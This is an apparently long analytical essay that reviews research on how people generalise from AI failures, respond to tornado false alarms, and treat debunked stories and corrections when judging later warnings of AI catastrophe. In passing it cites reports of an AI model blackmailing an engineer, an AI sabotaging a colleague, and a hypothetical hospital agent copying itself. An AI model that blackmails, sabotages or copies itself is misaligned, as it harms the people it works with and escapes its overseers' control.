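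The strange mistakes reduced people's estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the understandable ones did, and their trust by 75% more. Afterwards, participants could choose a link to Dewey or to a collection of parenting articles. Of those who had seen the strange mistakes, 39% chose Dewey, compared with 49% of the others. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group (about 6 people) and 3.3% of the second (about 15) used it. Because so few people used Dewey, the choice of link is the firmer result.

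These results fit the railway experiment, in which people lowered their rating of an AI more when it missed someone a human would have spotted. Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, so some parents may have turned away from a good service. Dreyfuss and Raux still decline to call projection a bias, because a user who knows little about how an AI works has few better starting points than how a person would perform.

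### What people learn from using AI

Most of these participants judged AI from a story or a few examples, but people who use AI also see it succeed and fail. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) studied how people's experience with an AI on one task affects what they expect of it on the next. They had 240 Americans do three tasks with what appeared to be a single AI assistant. Its answers were scripted to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel plans and 90% on questions about pictures. Each task had ten rounds, and after each round participants saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

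People whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate about 3 points higher. General optimism about AI could explain some of this, but the order of the tasks was random, and people also expected more of the AI if it had actually been more accurate on the previous task. Biswas and colleagues regard this as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, since the same assistant did all three tasks and one that is good at one task may well be good at another.

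Within each task, people changed their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as much as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence. A single mistake therefore changed their estimates too little, at least when they were watching a long series of successes and failures. A news story, by contrast, presents one failure and usually leaves out the times the system worked.

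This experiment used the same assistant throughout, whereas Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024), in *One Bad Apple*, studied different systems. According to Biswas and colleagues' summary, people became less willing to use unrelated algorithms after one performed poorly.

The evidence on people who use AI every day is less direct. The technology workers in the study by Longoni and colleagues generalised as much as everyone else, but people can work in technology without using AI much. The study's test of AI knowledge also left out everyday experience with products such as voice assistants, which Longoni and colleagues suggest as a subject for further research. About a quarter of the participants in the first sabotage study used AI or robotic devices at work, but Manoli and colleagues report their main results for all participants combined.

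Daily use probably has no single effect, because people use AI for different things. A translator who finds it reliable and an accountant who keeps finding errors in its work will bring different expectations to the same failure story. This may be why the German and American surveys had different results on whether people who know AI better worry less. The surveys measured familiarity with AI or knowledge of it, but not how well it had worked for people.

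### Two mistakes with opposite lessons

None of these experiments asked about catastrophe, so applying their results to warnings about hostile AI means extrapolating from benefit errors, office sabotage and parenting advice to a much larger danger. This is easier to follow if we separate two beliefs that make these warnings plausible: that AI could become capable enough to do enormous harm, and that it might act against people.

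In the report that Claude had blackmailed an engineer, the model, like Ezal, appeared to harm a colleague on purpose and for its own benefit. If the sabotage result carries over, readers of the report will expect more wrongdoing from every AI, including those of other companies. The blackmail also took some skill, since the model had to notice a secret and see how to use it. Readers would then believe more strongly that AI is capable and that it will do wrong, so a later warning that AI might turn on people should sound more plausible to them.

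When an AI miscounts the "r"s in "strawberry", a reader who judges AI as if it were human will conclude that it can't think very well, because a child could have counted them correctly. If the reader also assumes that AIs are much alike, they will extend that conclusion to all of them, and a warning about superintelligence will sound absurd. One person who rejected the 2023 extinction statement seems to have reasoned this way, citing Siri's failure to transcribe a text message. But in the laboratory, an embarrassing failure lowered expectations only slightly more than an excusable one, so a single silly mistake may have little effect on a reader who has also seen AI do something difficult.

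Some stories fit both patterns. The false police tip was clumsy but also looked like a lie, so readers could take it as a sign of incompetence or malice.

A silly mistake can also make people more afraid, depending on the danger they have in mind. Suppose the nurse hears that an AI agent at another hospital assigned a patient to a bed in a closed ward. She may find it harder to believe that such a program could take over the world, but worry more about the one that assigns beds at her own hospital. An incompetent system is dangerous if people put it in charge of something important. If a poll included only a question about whether she was "concerned about AI", her answer would reflect her increased worry but not her increased doubt about a takeover.

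Warnings also require people to generalise from today's systems to future ones, which may be harder than generalising from Michigan's algorithm to Arkansas's. If Dai and colleagues are right that people think AI cannot learn from its errors, some will assume that a system that miscounts the letters in "strawberry" today will always be that limited. Someone issuing a warning could reply that future systems will be very different, much as Longoni and colleagues told participants that the states' algorithms had little in common. That reply might stop people from dismissing the warning because of the miscounted letters, but it would also make the blackmail weaker evidence for it.

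## False alarms in tornado warnings

One mistake by an AI may have little effect on how people respond to later warnings, but a long run of false alarms could have more. Researchers have studied this most closely with tornado warnings in the United States, about three in four of which are false alarms. Meteorologists have long feared that this leads people to ignore the warnings, which is known as the cry-wolf effect.

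That fear grew after a tornado killed 158 people in Joplin, Missouri, in May 2011. Forecasters had given timely and accurate warnings, according to LeClerc's *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014). A nurse at a Joplin hospital told the meteorologist Davies that people there heard sirens so often that they were "like, tone deaf" (*Do we warn too much?*, 2011).

### What the false alarm ratio counts

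The National Weather Service counts a warning as a false alarm if no tornado touches down in the warned area during the warned period. The false alarm ratio is the number of false alarms divided by the number of warnings. If an office issues 20 warnings in a year and tornadoes follow 5 of them, the other 15 are false alarms and the ratio is 15/20, or 75%. If two more tornadoes strike without warning, the office has warned of 5 of the 7 tornadoes, or 71%.

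The office could reduce its false alarms by waiting for stronger evidence. If it then issued only 12 warnings and 4 came true, its false alarm ratio would fall to 67%, but it would detect only 4 of 7 tornadoes, or 57%.

After the Joplin tornado, critics called for fewer false alarms, and in 2012 forecasters across the country seem to have raised their threshold for issuing a warning, according to *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018). False alarms fell, but so did the share of tornadoes that people were warned about in advance, from 70% in 2011 to 50% in 2016. Most of the additional tornadoes missed were weak. Brooks and Correia estimate that, at a false alarm ratio of about 75%, cutting the ratio by one percentage point lowers the share of tornadoes detected by about two points unless forecasting improves.

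*Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Weather Service met its target for false alarms, now at most 71% of warnings, in 9 of the last 12 years, but consistently missed its target for detection. Fewer false alarms save lives only if people respond better to the remaining warnings, by enough to make up for the tornadoes that forecasters miss.

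### Deaths, and what people did when warned

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004 across areas with different false alarm ratios. They estimated that, other things being equal, tornadoes caused 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries where the ratio was one standard deviation higher.

Death counts have the advantage of not depending on anyone's memory, but they can't show whether the victims heard a warning and ignored it. Areas with many false alarms may also be more dangerous for reasons the statistical model left out.

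For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 people in 17 places, within about a month of a tornado or a warning there, and asked what they had done. People in counties with higher official false alarm ratios were less likely to have taken any protective action. The researchers estimated that a ratio 10 percentage points higher reduced the odds of acting by about 18%.

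Yet these people didn't seem to know that false alarms were common. Almost two-thirds rated their frequency as 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (all the time), although the official false alarm ratio was above 50% in most of the areas. Their ratings did not predict whether they had acted. Perhaps people learn not to act on warnings without keeping track of how many are false. But the sample included only 17 places, so some other difference between them could also explain the result, and Trainor and colleagues urge "significant caution" in interpreting it.

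A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such link. It surveyed about 4,000 residents of 12 southeastern states online. On average, people put the false alarm ratio in their area at 39%, when the true average was about 87%. Neither their guesses nor their reported behaviour had any detectable relation to the true ratio in their county. Those who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have taken protective action, the opposite of a cry-wolf effect. This may be because people who follow the weather closely notice more false alarms and also take shelter more often.

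Lim and colleagues also asked how people would react after a false alarm. About 58% said they would be more likely to listen to the next warning and follow its directions, while 38% said they would be more likely to second-guess it. Respondents also reported much more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, and no more anger. These answers are probably too flattering, since few people like to admit to ignoring warnings.

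More worryingly, 55% would look for more information before deciding whether to act. In Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, a resident of Carnation, a town with a history of false sirens, similarly said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. People who take warnings seriously can still lose several minutes this way. From 2012 to 2016, tornadoes that forecasters warned of in advance arrived only about 16 minutes after the warning, on average.

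### Salting the roads

In a laboratory, researchers can control how many false alarms people get. LeClerc's dissertation describes such an experiment, which LeClerc and Joslyn later published in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015). In it, 354 students decided whether to salt a town's roads on each of 60 winter nights. Salting cost $1,000 in play money, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was above 20%.

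Most students got advice from a computer program. LeClerc varied how likely freezing had to be before the program advised salting. There were 18 freezing nights.

| Chance of freezing needed | Times program advised salting | False alarms | Freezing nights missed | Trust (1–6) | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
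| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

The compliance score compares students' choices with those of students who got no advice, so 1.00 means the advice made no difference. The students with the most false alarms trusted the program least and made the worst decisions, which is a cry-wolf effect. But those with the fewest false alarms ignored the advice, even though they said they trusted it most. LeClerc suspects that the missed freezes were the reason.

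The most profitable threshold was 20%, and 64% of the warnings it produced were false alarms. Good advice can therefore produce a high false alarm ratio if ignoring a true warning does much more harm than obeying a false one.

The experiment tested only false alarm ratios between 53% and 68%, so it can't show how people would respond if false alarms were rare. The students were also playing for a few dollars, and a family deciding whether to shelter in a bathroom might behave differently.

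### Why the studies disagree

Some researchers used official records of false alarms and others asked people for their impressions. They also measured different outcomes.

| Study | Measure of false alarms | Outcome | With more false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | official ratio | deaths and injuries | more of both |
| Trainor and colleagues | official ratio | reported action | less action |
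| Trainor and colleagues | people's impressions | reported action | no clear difference |
| Lim and colleagues | official ratio | reported action | no clear difference |
| Lim and colleagues | people's impressions | reported action | slightly more action |
| LeClerc and Joslyn | set by the researchers | trust | less trust |
| LeClerc and Joslyn | set by the researchers | compliance | highest in the middle |

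The studies directly conflict on whether the official false alarm ratio affects what people do. Trainor and colleagues asked about a recent event, so their respondents probably remembered it better. Lim and colleagues covered far more places, but about 30% of their respondents lived in counties where every tornado warning in five years had been a false alarm. With so many respondents at the maximum ratio, an effect would have been harder to detect.

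Results are even less consistent for how common people think false alarms are. Lim and colleagues cite a survey of Nebraska students in which those who thought false alarms were more common were less likely to seek shelter.

The evidence on trust is more consistent. In the telephone survey, people in counties with higher official false alarm ratios trusted their local forecasters slightly less. Another study, which both Trainor and Lim cite, found that false alarms and missed tornadoes both reduced trust in the Weather Service, and that people with less trust were less willing to respond to future warnings. But that study measured only what people intended to do, and LeClerc's results with students show that trust and compliance can move in different directions.

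*False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023), a short review from the UCL Warning Research Centre, is too confident about tornadoes when it concludes that frequent false alarms make warnings less effective over time. Brooks told the Washington Post that social science on the subject is "difficult to conduct and often inconclusive", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Bewley and colleagues found that the Weather Service does not assess how well its tornado warnings communicate the risk, so it can't settle the question from its own records.

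Forecasters get conflicting advice. Lim and colleagues think forecasters should issue a warning when undecided. The Alabama forecaster James Spann told The Christian Science Monitor that he would accept slightly later warnings in exchange for fewer false alarms. Simmons and Sutter's estimates suggest that neither policy would save lives overall, because the benefits and harms of each roughly cancel out.

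### What softens the effect

People may forgive a false alarm more easily if they know the reason for it. When Trainor and colleagues asked what a false alarm was, 41% described a reasonable warning about a storm that then changed, while 35% described a warning without good cause. One person in the second group said forecasters "lied to us". The Weather Service has no routine way to tell people that a warning was false, or why.

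The UCL review and The Society Pages recommend explaining false alarms. Officials in Louisiana did this after preparing for a storm that turned east. "The threat was real" at the time, their spokesman Mike Steele said in an article posted by the University of Washington. The advice is sensible, but there is little evidence for it. In the telephone survey, people's definition of a false alarm did not predict whether they had taken action. In another of LeClerc's experiments, explaining how the program worked did not make students follow its advice, but that differs from explaining a particular near miss.

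The evidence for stating probabilities is better. With the threshold at 20%, adding the chance of freezing to the advice raised students' compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and improved their decisions. Raising the threshold to 30% reduced false alarms from 64% to 60% but had no detectable effect on students who saw only the advice.

Showing people a low probability can also make their decisions worse. In an earlier version of the game, salting was worthwhile when the chance of freezing was above 17%. When the chance was between 17% and 23%, students who were shown the probability salted less often than those who were shown only a temperature forecast. They may have thought the number was too small to act on. Giving students both the probability and a recommendation reduced their errors overall.

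People may also be more tolerant of false alarms about a hazard they have seen. Steele called Hurricane Katrina "a game-changer" and said, "You just don't take a chance." LeClerc cites research suggesting that most people who evacuate unnecessarily for a hurricane will evacuate again. But Trainor and colleagues found no clear difference in behaviour between people who had experienced a tornado and those who had not. They counted any tornado, however, and most do far less damage than Katrina did.

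### How far the comparison with AI holds

The counties in Lim's survey had about 13 tornado warnings each in five years, all from the Weather Service. Most tornado warnings last an hour or less, so residents usually know by the end of the day whether a tornado came. Warnings of AI catastrophe come from company heads, former employees, academics and campaigners, who often disagree, and many give no date. Nobody can calculate a meaningful false alarm ratio for these warnings, because most have not expired.

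A tornado warning that expires without a tornado is a false alarm by definition. But the absence of a catastrophe so far does not show that an AI warning was wrong, because the danger may still lie ahead or may have been real but unlikely. Precautions can also make a correct AI warning look like a false alarm. Taking shelter doesn't stop a tornado, but companies that respond to a warning by fixing a dangerous system could prevent the catastrophe.

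A long list of unfulfilled AI warnings could be consistent with good judgement. In the salting game, a loss five times the cost of prevention made it worth acting on a 20% chance. If the loss were 100 times the cost, it would be worth acting on any chance above 1%, and up to 99% of justified warnings could go unfulfilled. But unfounded warnings also go unfulfilled, so this doesn't show that any particular AI warning is justified. Nobody can check a probability of human extinction against past cases, as forecasters can with thousands of storms.

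Residents can blame a false tornado warning on the Weather Service, but AI warnings come from many sources, so it is unclear whose reputation suffers when a prediction fails. The person who rejected the 2023 extinction statement because of their own failed prediction in 1984 treated all such warnings as a single track record. If many people do this, one careless campaigner could damage everyone's credibility. The tornado studies can't show whether people do this, because residents had only one official source to judge.

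The findings on casualties and sheltering should not carry over to AI. People under a tornado warning can protect themselves simply by taking shelter at once, whereas people who hear that AI may cause a catastrophe can do little beyond supporting a policy. Waiting for confirmation is dangerous when a tornado is minutes away, but it is usually a good response to an AI warning, because there is time to see what other experts think.

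People in the Southeast underestimated the false alarm ratio by nearly 50 percentage points, even though they could hear the sirens and see the weather. Non-experts are unlikely to keep a more accurate count of failed AI predictions. In the telephone survey, people who trusted their forecasters thought false alarms were rarer, so impressions of the AI record may also depend on whom people already trust.

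The difference between trust and action should also carry over to AI warnings. Most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies but still want AI development to slow down, so a fall in trust after a failed prediction would not necessarily reduce support for precautions. Warning less often could also damage trust if AI then caused a serious harm that nobody had warned about.

LeClerc's results on low probabilities are relevant to estimates such as Hubinger's. Some people will think that a 10% chance of extinction is too low to worry about, so a warning may work better if it includes advice on what to do. This lesson is tentative because students in the game could learn from 60 nights of results, which people judging extinction risk cannot do.

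Nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe the way people lived through Hurricane Katrina. The closest experiences are smaller incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in, which made catastrophic risks seem more plausible to people in focus groups.

The comparison with tornado warnings works best for AI warnings that have a named source and a date. Amodei's warning about rogue agents comes close, although his six months were not a deadline. Pollsters could ask the same people before and after March 2027 whether they trust him, trust others who warn about AI, and support safety rules. If no takeover happens and only trust in Amodei falls, the damage from this one apparent false alarm is limited to its source.

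## Whether a debunked story weakens or strengthens the next warning

Tornado researchers could study false alarms because forecasters have issued thousands of them. For AI, researchers would need to show people a failure story, tell them it was false and then give them a credible warning, and nobody seems to have published such an experiment. The nearest evidence comes from corrections of other false claims, and it suggests that a debunked story has two opposing effects. People may still think the danger is slightly more likely than they did before they heard the story, which makes the next warning easier to believe, but they may also become slightly more doubtful of what they read, which makes it harder to believe. Both effects are usually small, and which is larger probably depends on who gives the next warning.

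### Resistance from a refuted weak argument

The psychologist William McGuire suspected that people are easily talked out of beliefs they have never had to defend. They avoid hearing objections, so they feel sure of themselves but have no answers ready. Hearing a weak objection together with its refutation should prompt them to prepare a defence, much as a weakened virus prompts the body to.

McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, tested this on 168 psychology students. He chose four health beliefs that nearly all students accepted, such as the belief that everyone should brush their teeth after every meal. On a scale from 1 to 15, belief averaged 12.44 among students who read nothing on the subject. A 600-word attack citing supposed new research lowered the average to 9.94.

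Some students first read a text that raised two objections to the belief and refuted them, some read two arguments for the belief, and some read both texts. The attack then used either the refuted objections or new ones. The table shows how strongly the students held the belief afterwards.

| Read before the attack | Attack with refuted objections | Attack with new objections |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 9.94 |
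| Refuted objections | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Arguments in favour | – | 10.54 |
| Both | 11.51 | 11.25 |

Refuting an objection protected the belief almost completely against that objection, but not at all against new ones.

For AI, the belief under attack might be that machines stay under human control, and the debunked story would be the weak attack. If an engineer explains why the hospital's agent could not have copied itself, readers may later use that explanation to dismiss a sound warning about runaway agents.

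McGuire's results suggest that the effect on the next warning depends on what the correction contains. A fact-check that only shows the hospital does not exist gives readers no argument to use against later warnings. The engineer's explanation gives them one, but it should work only against warnings that rely on the same point. Readers should resist the widest range of warnings after an article that also gives general reasons to think AI is safe, since students who had read both kinds of text resisted new objections fairly well.

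Later research casts doubt on the difference between old and new objections. *Inoculation works and health advocacy backfires* cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) in which people who had seen some objections refuted resisted new objections just as well as the refuted ones. If that is right, even debunking one story could make people more resistant to a wide range of warnings.

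McGuire also chose beliefs that his students had hardly ever heard anyone question. Few Americans now take the safety of AI for granted in that way, since most already worry that AI could threaten human survival. For worried readers, the correction is an attack on what they believe. If the same article adds that such an event could still happen, as the officer in the drone story did, they read a rebuttal along with the attack. By McGuire's logic, this might make them harder to reassure, although nobody has tested it.

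### Doubt that spreads to true information

A correction can also make people doubt accurate information. In April 2017, researchers tested this tainted truth effect on 434 American adults. Participants watched a four-minute video of three speeches in Congress and later read a vague, accurate or partly false news article about it. Half of the participants then saw a notice that some of the article's information was inaccurate, even if they had read the vague or accurate version. Finally, everyone took a test on 20 facts from the video.

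The notice helped people who had read false details. They chose the false answer less often, and their score on the affected questions rose from 46% to 52%, though the increase could be chance. But where the article had been accurate, the notice lowered scores from 72–76% to 68–70%. People who had read the vague article scored 59%, so the notice removed only part of the benefit of reading accurate news. Only one of the three comparisons between warned and unwarned readers on accurate details was statistically significant.

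The experiment's credibility ratings are more useful here than its memory results, which don't directly measure belief in a warning. The notice lowered people's opinion of the article accused in it by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale but did not change their opinion of the video. For AI stories, this suggests that a debunking hurts the credibility of the outlet or speaker who told the story much more than that of others who warn about AI. The comparison somewhat understates the harm to those others, because people had watched the video themselves and had little reason to doubt it.

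In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) tested whether efforts to counter misinformation also make people doubt true information. In autumn 2022 they showed 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong two posts on an imitation of Facebook. Different groups saw fact-checks, tips for spotting false or biased news, or news coverage of misinformation, while a control group saw none of these. Everyone then rated the accuracy of three true and two false statements from 1 to 4.

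In the United States, fact-checks lowered ratings of the false statements by 0.35 to 0.37 points. Fact-checks that focused on who had made the false claim also lowered ratings of the true statements, by 0.11 points. Those that focused on the claim itself had no clear effect on ratings of true statements in the United States, but lowered them by 0.16 points in Poland. When news coverage gave no sense of how rare misinformation is, it lowered Americans' ratings of false and true statements almost equally, by 0.14 and 0.13 points. None of the posts had a clear effect in Hong Kong.

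People learn that an AI story was debunked both from fact-checks and from news that the media fell for a hoax. Fact-checks reduce belief in falsehoods about three times as much as belief in truths, so on these figures they are a reasonable tradeoff, and a better one than a week of articles about gullible journalists.

But this doubt may fade before the next warning. When Hoes and colleagues questioned the Americans again a week later, all the effects had disappeared. Trust in journalists, scientists and other institutions had mostly not changed even initially. A single debunked story is therefore unlikely to make people doubt a warning three months later, though regular debunkings might sustain the doubt.

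People also start out fairly doubtful of news. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined experiments with 194,438 participants from 40 countries. People could tell true news from false quite well, but they were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true. If this holds for news about AI, the public is more likely to reject a sound report than to believe an invented one, and extra doubt would lead people to reject even more sound reports.

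### Better judgement or more doubt

Ideally, people who have seen a false AI story exposed would reject the next false one and still believe the next true one. Researchers have long disputed whether inoculation helps people tell true stories from false ones or only makes them doubt both.

Suppose a reader believes 8 out of 10 true reports about AI and 4 out of 10 false ones. If training leaves her believing 8 true reports and 2 false ones, her judgement has improved. If she instead believes 6 true reports and 2 false ones, she rejects just as many false reports but has only become harder to convince of true and false reports alike.

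Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate a reader's judgement from her threshold for belief. It assumes that she believes a report when it seems true enough to pass that threshold. The measure of judgement, d′, is z(share of true reports believed) − z(share of false reports believed), where z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. A reader who believes 8 of 10 true reports and 4 of 10 false ones has a d′ of 0.84 − (−0.25) = 1.09. If she then believes 8 true reports and 2 false ones, her d′ rises to 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68. If she instead believes 6 true reports and 2 false ones, her d′ stays at 0.25 − (−0.84) = 1.09, because she has only raised her threshold.

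Modern inoculation teaches people to recognise common tricks, such as playing on emotions, whereas McGuire's version refuted arguments against one belief. In the online game *Bad News*, players see weakened examples of these tricks and learn why they mislead. Early studies reported that players became better at spotting falsehoods.

*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed five studies of *Bad News* and a similar game. After playing, people rated all news as less true and were no better at telling true from false. The paper also cites an experiment in which a general warning about misleading information on social media lowered belief in both true and false headlines. A general reminder to be careful with AI scare stories could therefore reduce belief in accurate warnings more than correcting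 one named story would.

Four teams of Canadian undergraduates then repeated the experiment. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reports that 353 students rated 24 false and 8 true tweets before and after playing either *Bad News* or *Tetris*. After *Bad News*, belief fell by 0.58 standard deviations for false tweets and 0.51 for true ones.

Supporters of inoculation replied with a much larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which covered 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that games and videos improved judgement without adding general doubt. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, found this fairly persuasive but noted that all the data came from the research group's own studies. If those studies used false items with unrealistically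 obvious signs of manipulation, for example, including more such studies would not fix the problem.

*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, an analysis of almost the same size, came to the opposite conclusion. Across 30 experiments with 30,530 people, inoculation and media literacy training made people more reluctant to believe news but no better at telling true from false. Paying people for correct answers did make them better at it, without adding doubt, which suggests that many people can judge news better than they usually bother to.

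Some of the doubt may come from the design of these studies. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a statement by the American Psychological Association, points out that scepticism can rise when a study contains more false items than true ones. The Canadian students saw three false tweets for every true one. But those who played *Tetris* saw the same ratio and became only slightly more doubtful, so the ratio can't explain all of the doubt.

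*Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* (Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest experiments, which had 19,735 participants. People aged 45 and over watched short videos about manipulative tactics and became slightly better at telling manipulative posts from others, by 0.08 to 0.38 standard deviations. Judging AI warnings takes a somewhat different skill, because a frightening message can be both manipulative and true.

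Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) addressed that problem in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*. They found appeals to fear in 30% of 214,646 claims that fact-checkers had examined, and appeals to authority in about 65%. A sound warning from a leading AI researcher also appeals to fear and authority. Guo and colleagues taught some of their 749 American participants to recognise such strategies, and reminded one group that using a persuasive technique does not make a claim false.

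Belief in true claims was almost the same in every group (5.08 to 5.09 out of 7). Compared with people who got no training, the group that also got the reminder was not clearly better at telling true claims from false ones overall, but the gap between its ratings of the two was 0.42 points wider on topics people found unfamiliar. This is mildly encouraging, because non-experts find many AI reports unfamiliar.

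Someone who only learns that an AI story was false gets no such training. That experience is more like reading the posts Hoes and colleagues used than like playing a game or taking a lesson, so it is safer to expect some temporary doubt about true reports.

### What a correction leaves behind

The continued influence effect works in the other direction. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* describes the standard experiment, in which people read 10 to 15 short messages about an unfolding event such as a warehouse fire. An early message suggests that someone stored flammable liquids carelessly, and a later one corrects this. When asked later what could have caused the explosions, many people still mention the liquids, even if they remember the correction.

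According to *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, a correction usually makes people rely less on a false claim, but they often still rely on it more than people who never saw it. The same comparison is right for AI scares, because a reader who has seen a story and its correction may be less worried than one who saw only the story but more worried than one who saw neither.

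Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, combined 32 studies with 6,527 people and found a small average effect. The correlation between having seen a corrected falsehood and what people thought afterwards was 0.05, which corresponds to about a quarter of one percent of the variation between people and was barely statistically significant.

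According to Walter and Tukachinsky, however, corrections work better when they come from the source of the false claim and fit the audience's worldview. They work less well when that source was credible, when people had heard the claim several times, or when the correction came late. The drone story had a credible source and dozens of outlets repeated it, which should have made the correction less effective. But it should have helped that the officer quickly corrected the story himself.

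Correcting yourself may also preserve trust. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a chatbot made a false statement, and then the chatbot, an expert or a web page corrected it. Belief in the statement fell by similar amounts in all three cases, but the chatbot kept its credibility only when it corrected itself. If people treat human speakers the same way, a researcher who promptly withdraws a false AI story will have more credibility when giving the next warning than one who is corrected by a fact-checker.

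Failure stories are negative, which probably adds to their influence. *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19* found lasting effects for negative false claims but not for positive ones. Corrections reduced the effects of both by the same amount, but the negative claims had changed people's attitudes more to begin with. So an invented story about an AI harming patients should still affect attitudes more after it is corrected than an invented story about one curing them.

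People tend to believe headlines more if they have seen them before. Corrections often repeat the false claim, and other people pass it on without the correction. *When forewarned is not forearmed* simulated this by repeating a false claim but attaching a warning label only once. People believed the claim more after a simple label than after one with an explanation. In an experiment with 5,271 people, warnings on some false headlines also made false headlines without warnings seem more accurate, perhaps because readers assumed that someone had checked them all. An AI story that nobody has debunked could likewise seem more plausible when other stories have been debunked.

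Thorough corrections can leave people more sceptical than they were at the start. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), an AI model argued for a conspiracy theory and increased people's belief in it. After researchers told them that the model had misled them and another copy of the model rebutted each false claim, their belief was 5.8 points lower than before the experiment. Few readers of a corrected AI story receive such a thorough correction.

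All these experiments measured belief in the false claim or in something close to it. None tested whether a corrected story about a fire at one warehouse makes people think fires are more likely elsewhere. The experiments on benefit errors and office sabotage suggest that people readily generalise from one AI to others, but nobody had told those participants that the story was false. We therefore don't know how much a debunked story adds to the general plausibility of AI disasters.

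### Leftover belief against lost trust

This example, with invented numbers, shows how the two effects combine. Suppose the nurse thinks there is a 20% chance that AI agents will cause a serious disaster (odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25). She reads the hospital story and then learns that it was false, but the story has made the danger easier to imagine, so her estimate settles at 27% (odds of 0.37).

Later she reads a credible warning, which would normally multiply her odds by 4. If she had never seen the hospital story, her odds would rise from 0.25 to 1, a 50% chance. If the debunking has made her trust such warnings less, the multiplier will be smaller.

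| What happened earlier | Estimate before the warning | Multiplier | Estimate after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No story | 20% | 4 | 50% |
| Debunked story, no trust lost | 27% | 4 | 60% |
| Debunked story, some trust lost | 27% | 3 | 53% |
| Debunked story, much trust lost | 27% | 2 | 43% |
| No leftover belief, some trust lost | 20% | 3 | 43% |
| Correction overshoots, no trust lost | 14% | 4 | 39% |

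She starts at 27%, or odds of about 0.37, so the break-even multiplier is about 2.7, which brings her odds to about 1. The debunked story has strengthened the warning if the warning's multiplier is above 2.7 and weakened it if the multiplier is below. More generally, leftover belief has raised her odds by a factor of about 1.5, so the warning's multiplier can fall by up to a third before she ends up less convinced than she would have been without the story.

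When the multiplier is 2, the nurse is more worried before the warning than if she had never seen the story. A pollster who questioned her then might conclude that debunked scares make people more ready to believe the next warning. The warning does raise her estimate, from 27% to 43%, so she hasn't dismissed it, but she is now less worried than if she had never seen the story. A single poll after a debunking therefore can't show how people will respond to the next warning.

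The result also depends on how persuasive the warning is, because lost trust can do serious damage only to a warning that would otherwise have changed the nurse's mind. A multiplier of 4 is far more than experiments have achieved with a short text. In the main AI Impacts survey, the average effect of one argument corresponds to a multiplier of roughly 1.07. If the nurse ignored a warning that weak, she would stay at 27%, while someone who had never seen the story would rise from 20% to only 21%. Her leftover belief would easily outweigh the lost trust, unless she distrusted the speaker so much that she took the warning as a sign of safety.

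### An experiment that would decide the question

The example shows that researchers need to measure both how much belief remains after a story is debunked and how much less persuasive the next warning becomes. The following design would separate these two effects by randomly assigning people to six groups.

| Group | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| A | neutral article | neutral article |
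| B | neutral article | AI warning |
| C | debunked AI story | neutral article |
| D | debunked AI story | AI warning from the same person |
| E | debunked AI story | AI warning from someone else |
| F | debunked story about food safety | AI warning from someone else |

The difference between C and A measures the leftover belief. Comparing E with B answers the main question of whether people respond differently to a credible warning after someone else's AI story has been debunked. The difference between D and E shows how much the speaker's own reputation matters. If F is also below B, people have become more doubtful of news in general rather than AI warnings in particular.

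The AI story could be the one about the hospital, told by an engineer. Participants should then be told that the engineer was describing a hypothetical case, but not whether it could happen. Otherwise, as in the drone case, researchers couldn't separate the effect of an expert's opinion from belief left over from the original story. A later version could add an expert's opinion to measure its effect.

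The warning should be about AI agents in general and should report real test results, so that it deserves to be believed. Every group should read the same warning from the same named person, and only the name on the earlier story should change. Researchers should also test several warnings beforehand and choose one that clearly raises people's estimates, because otherwise they could not detect whether the warning had become less effective.

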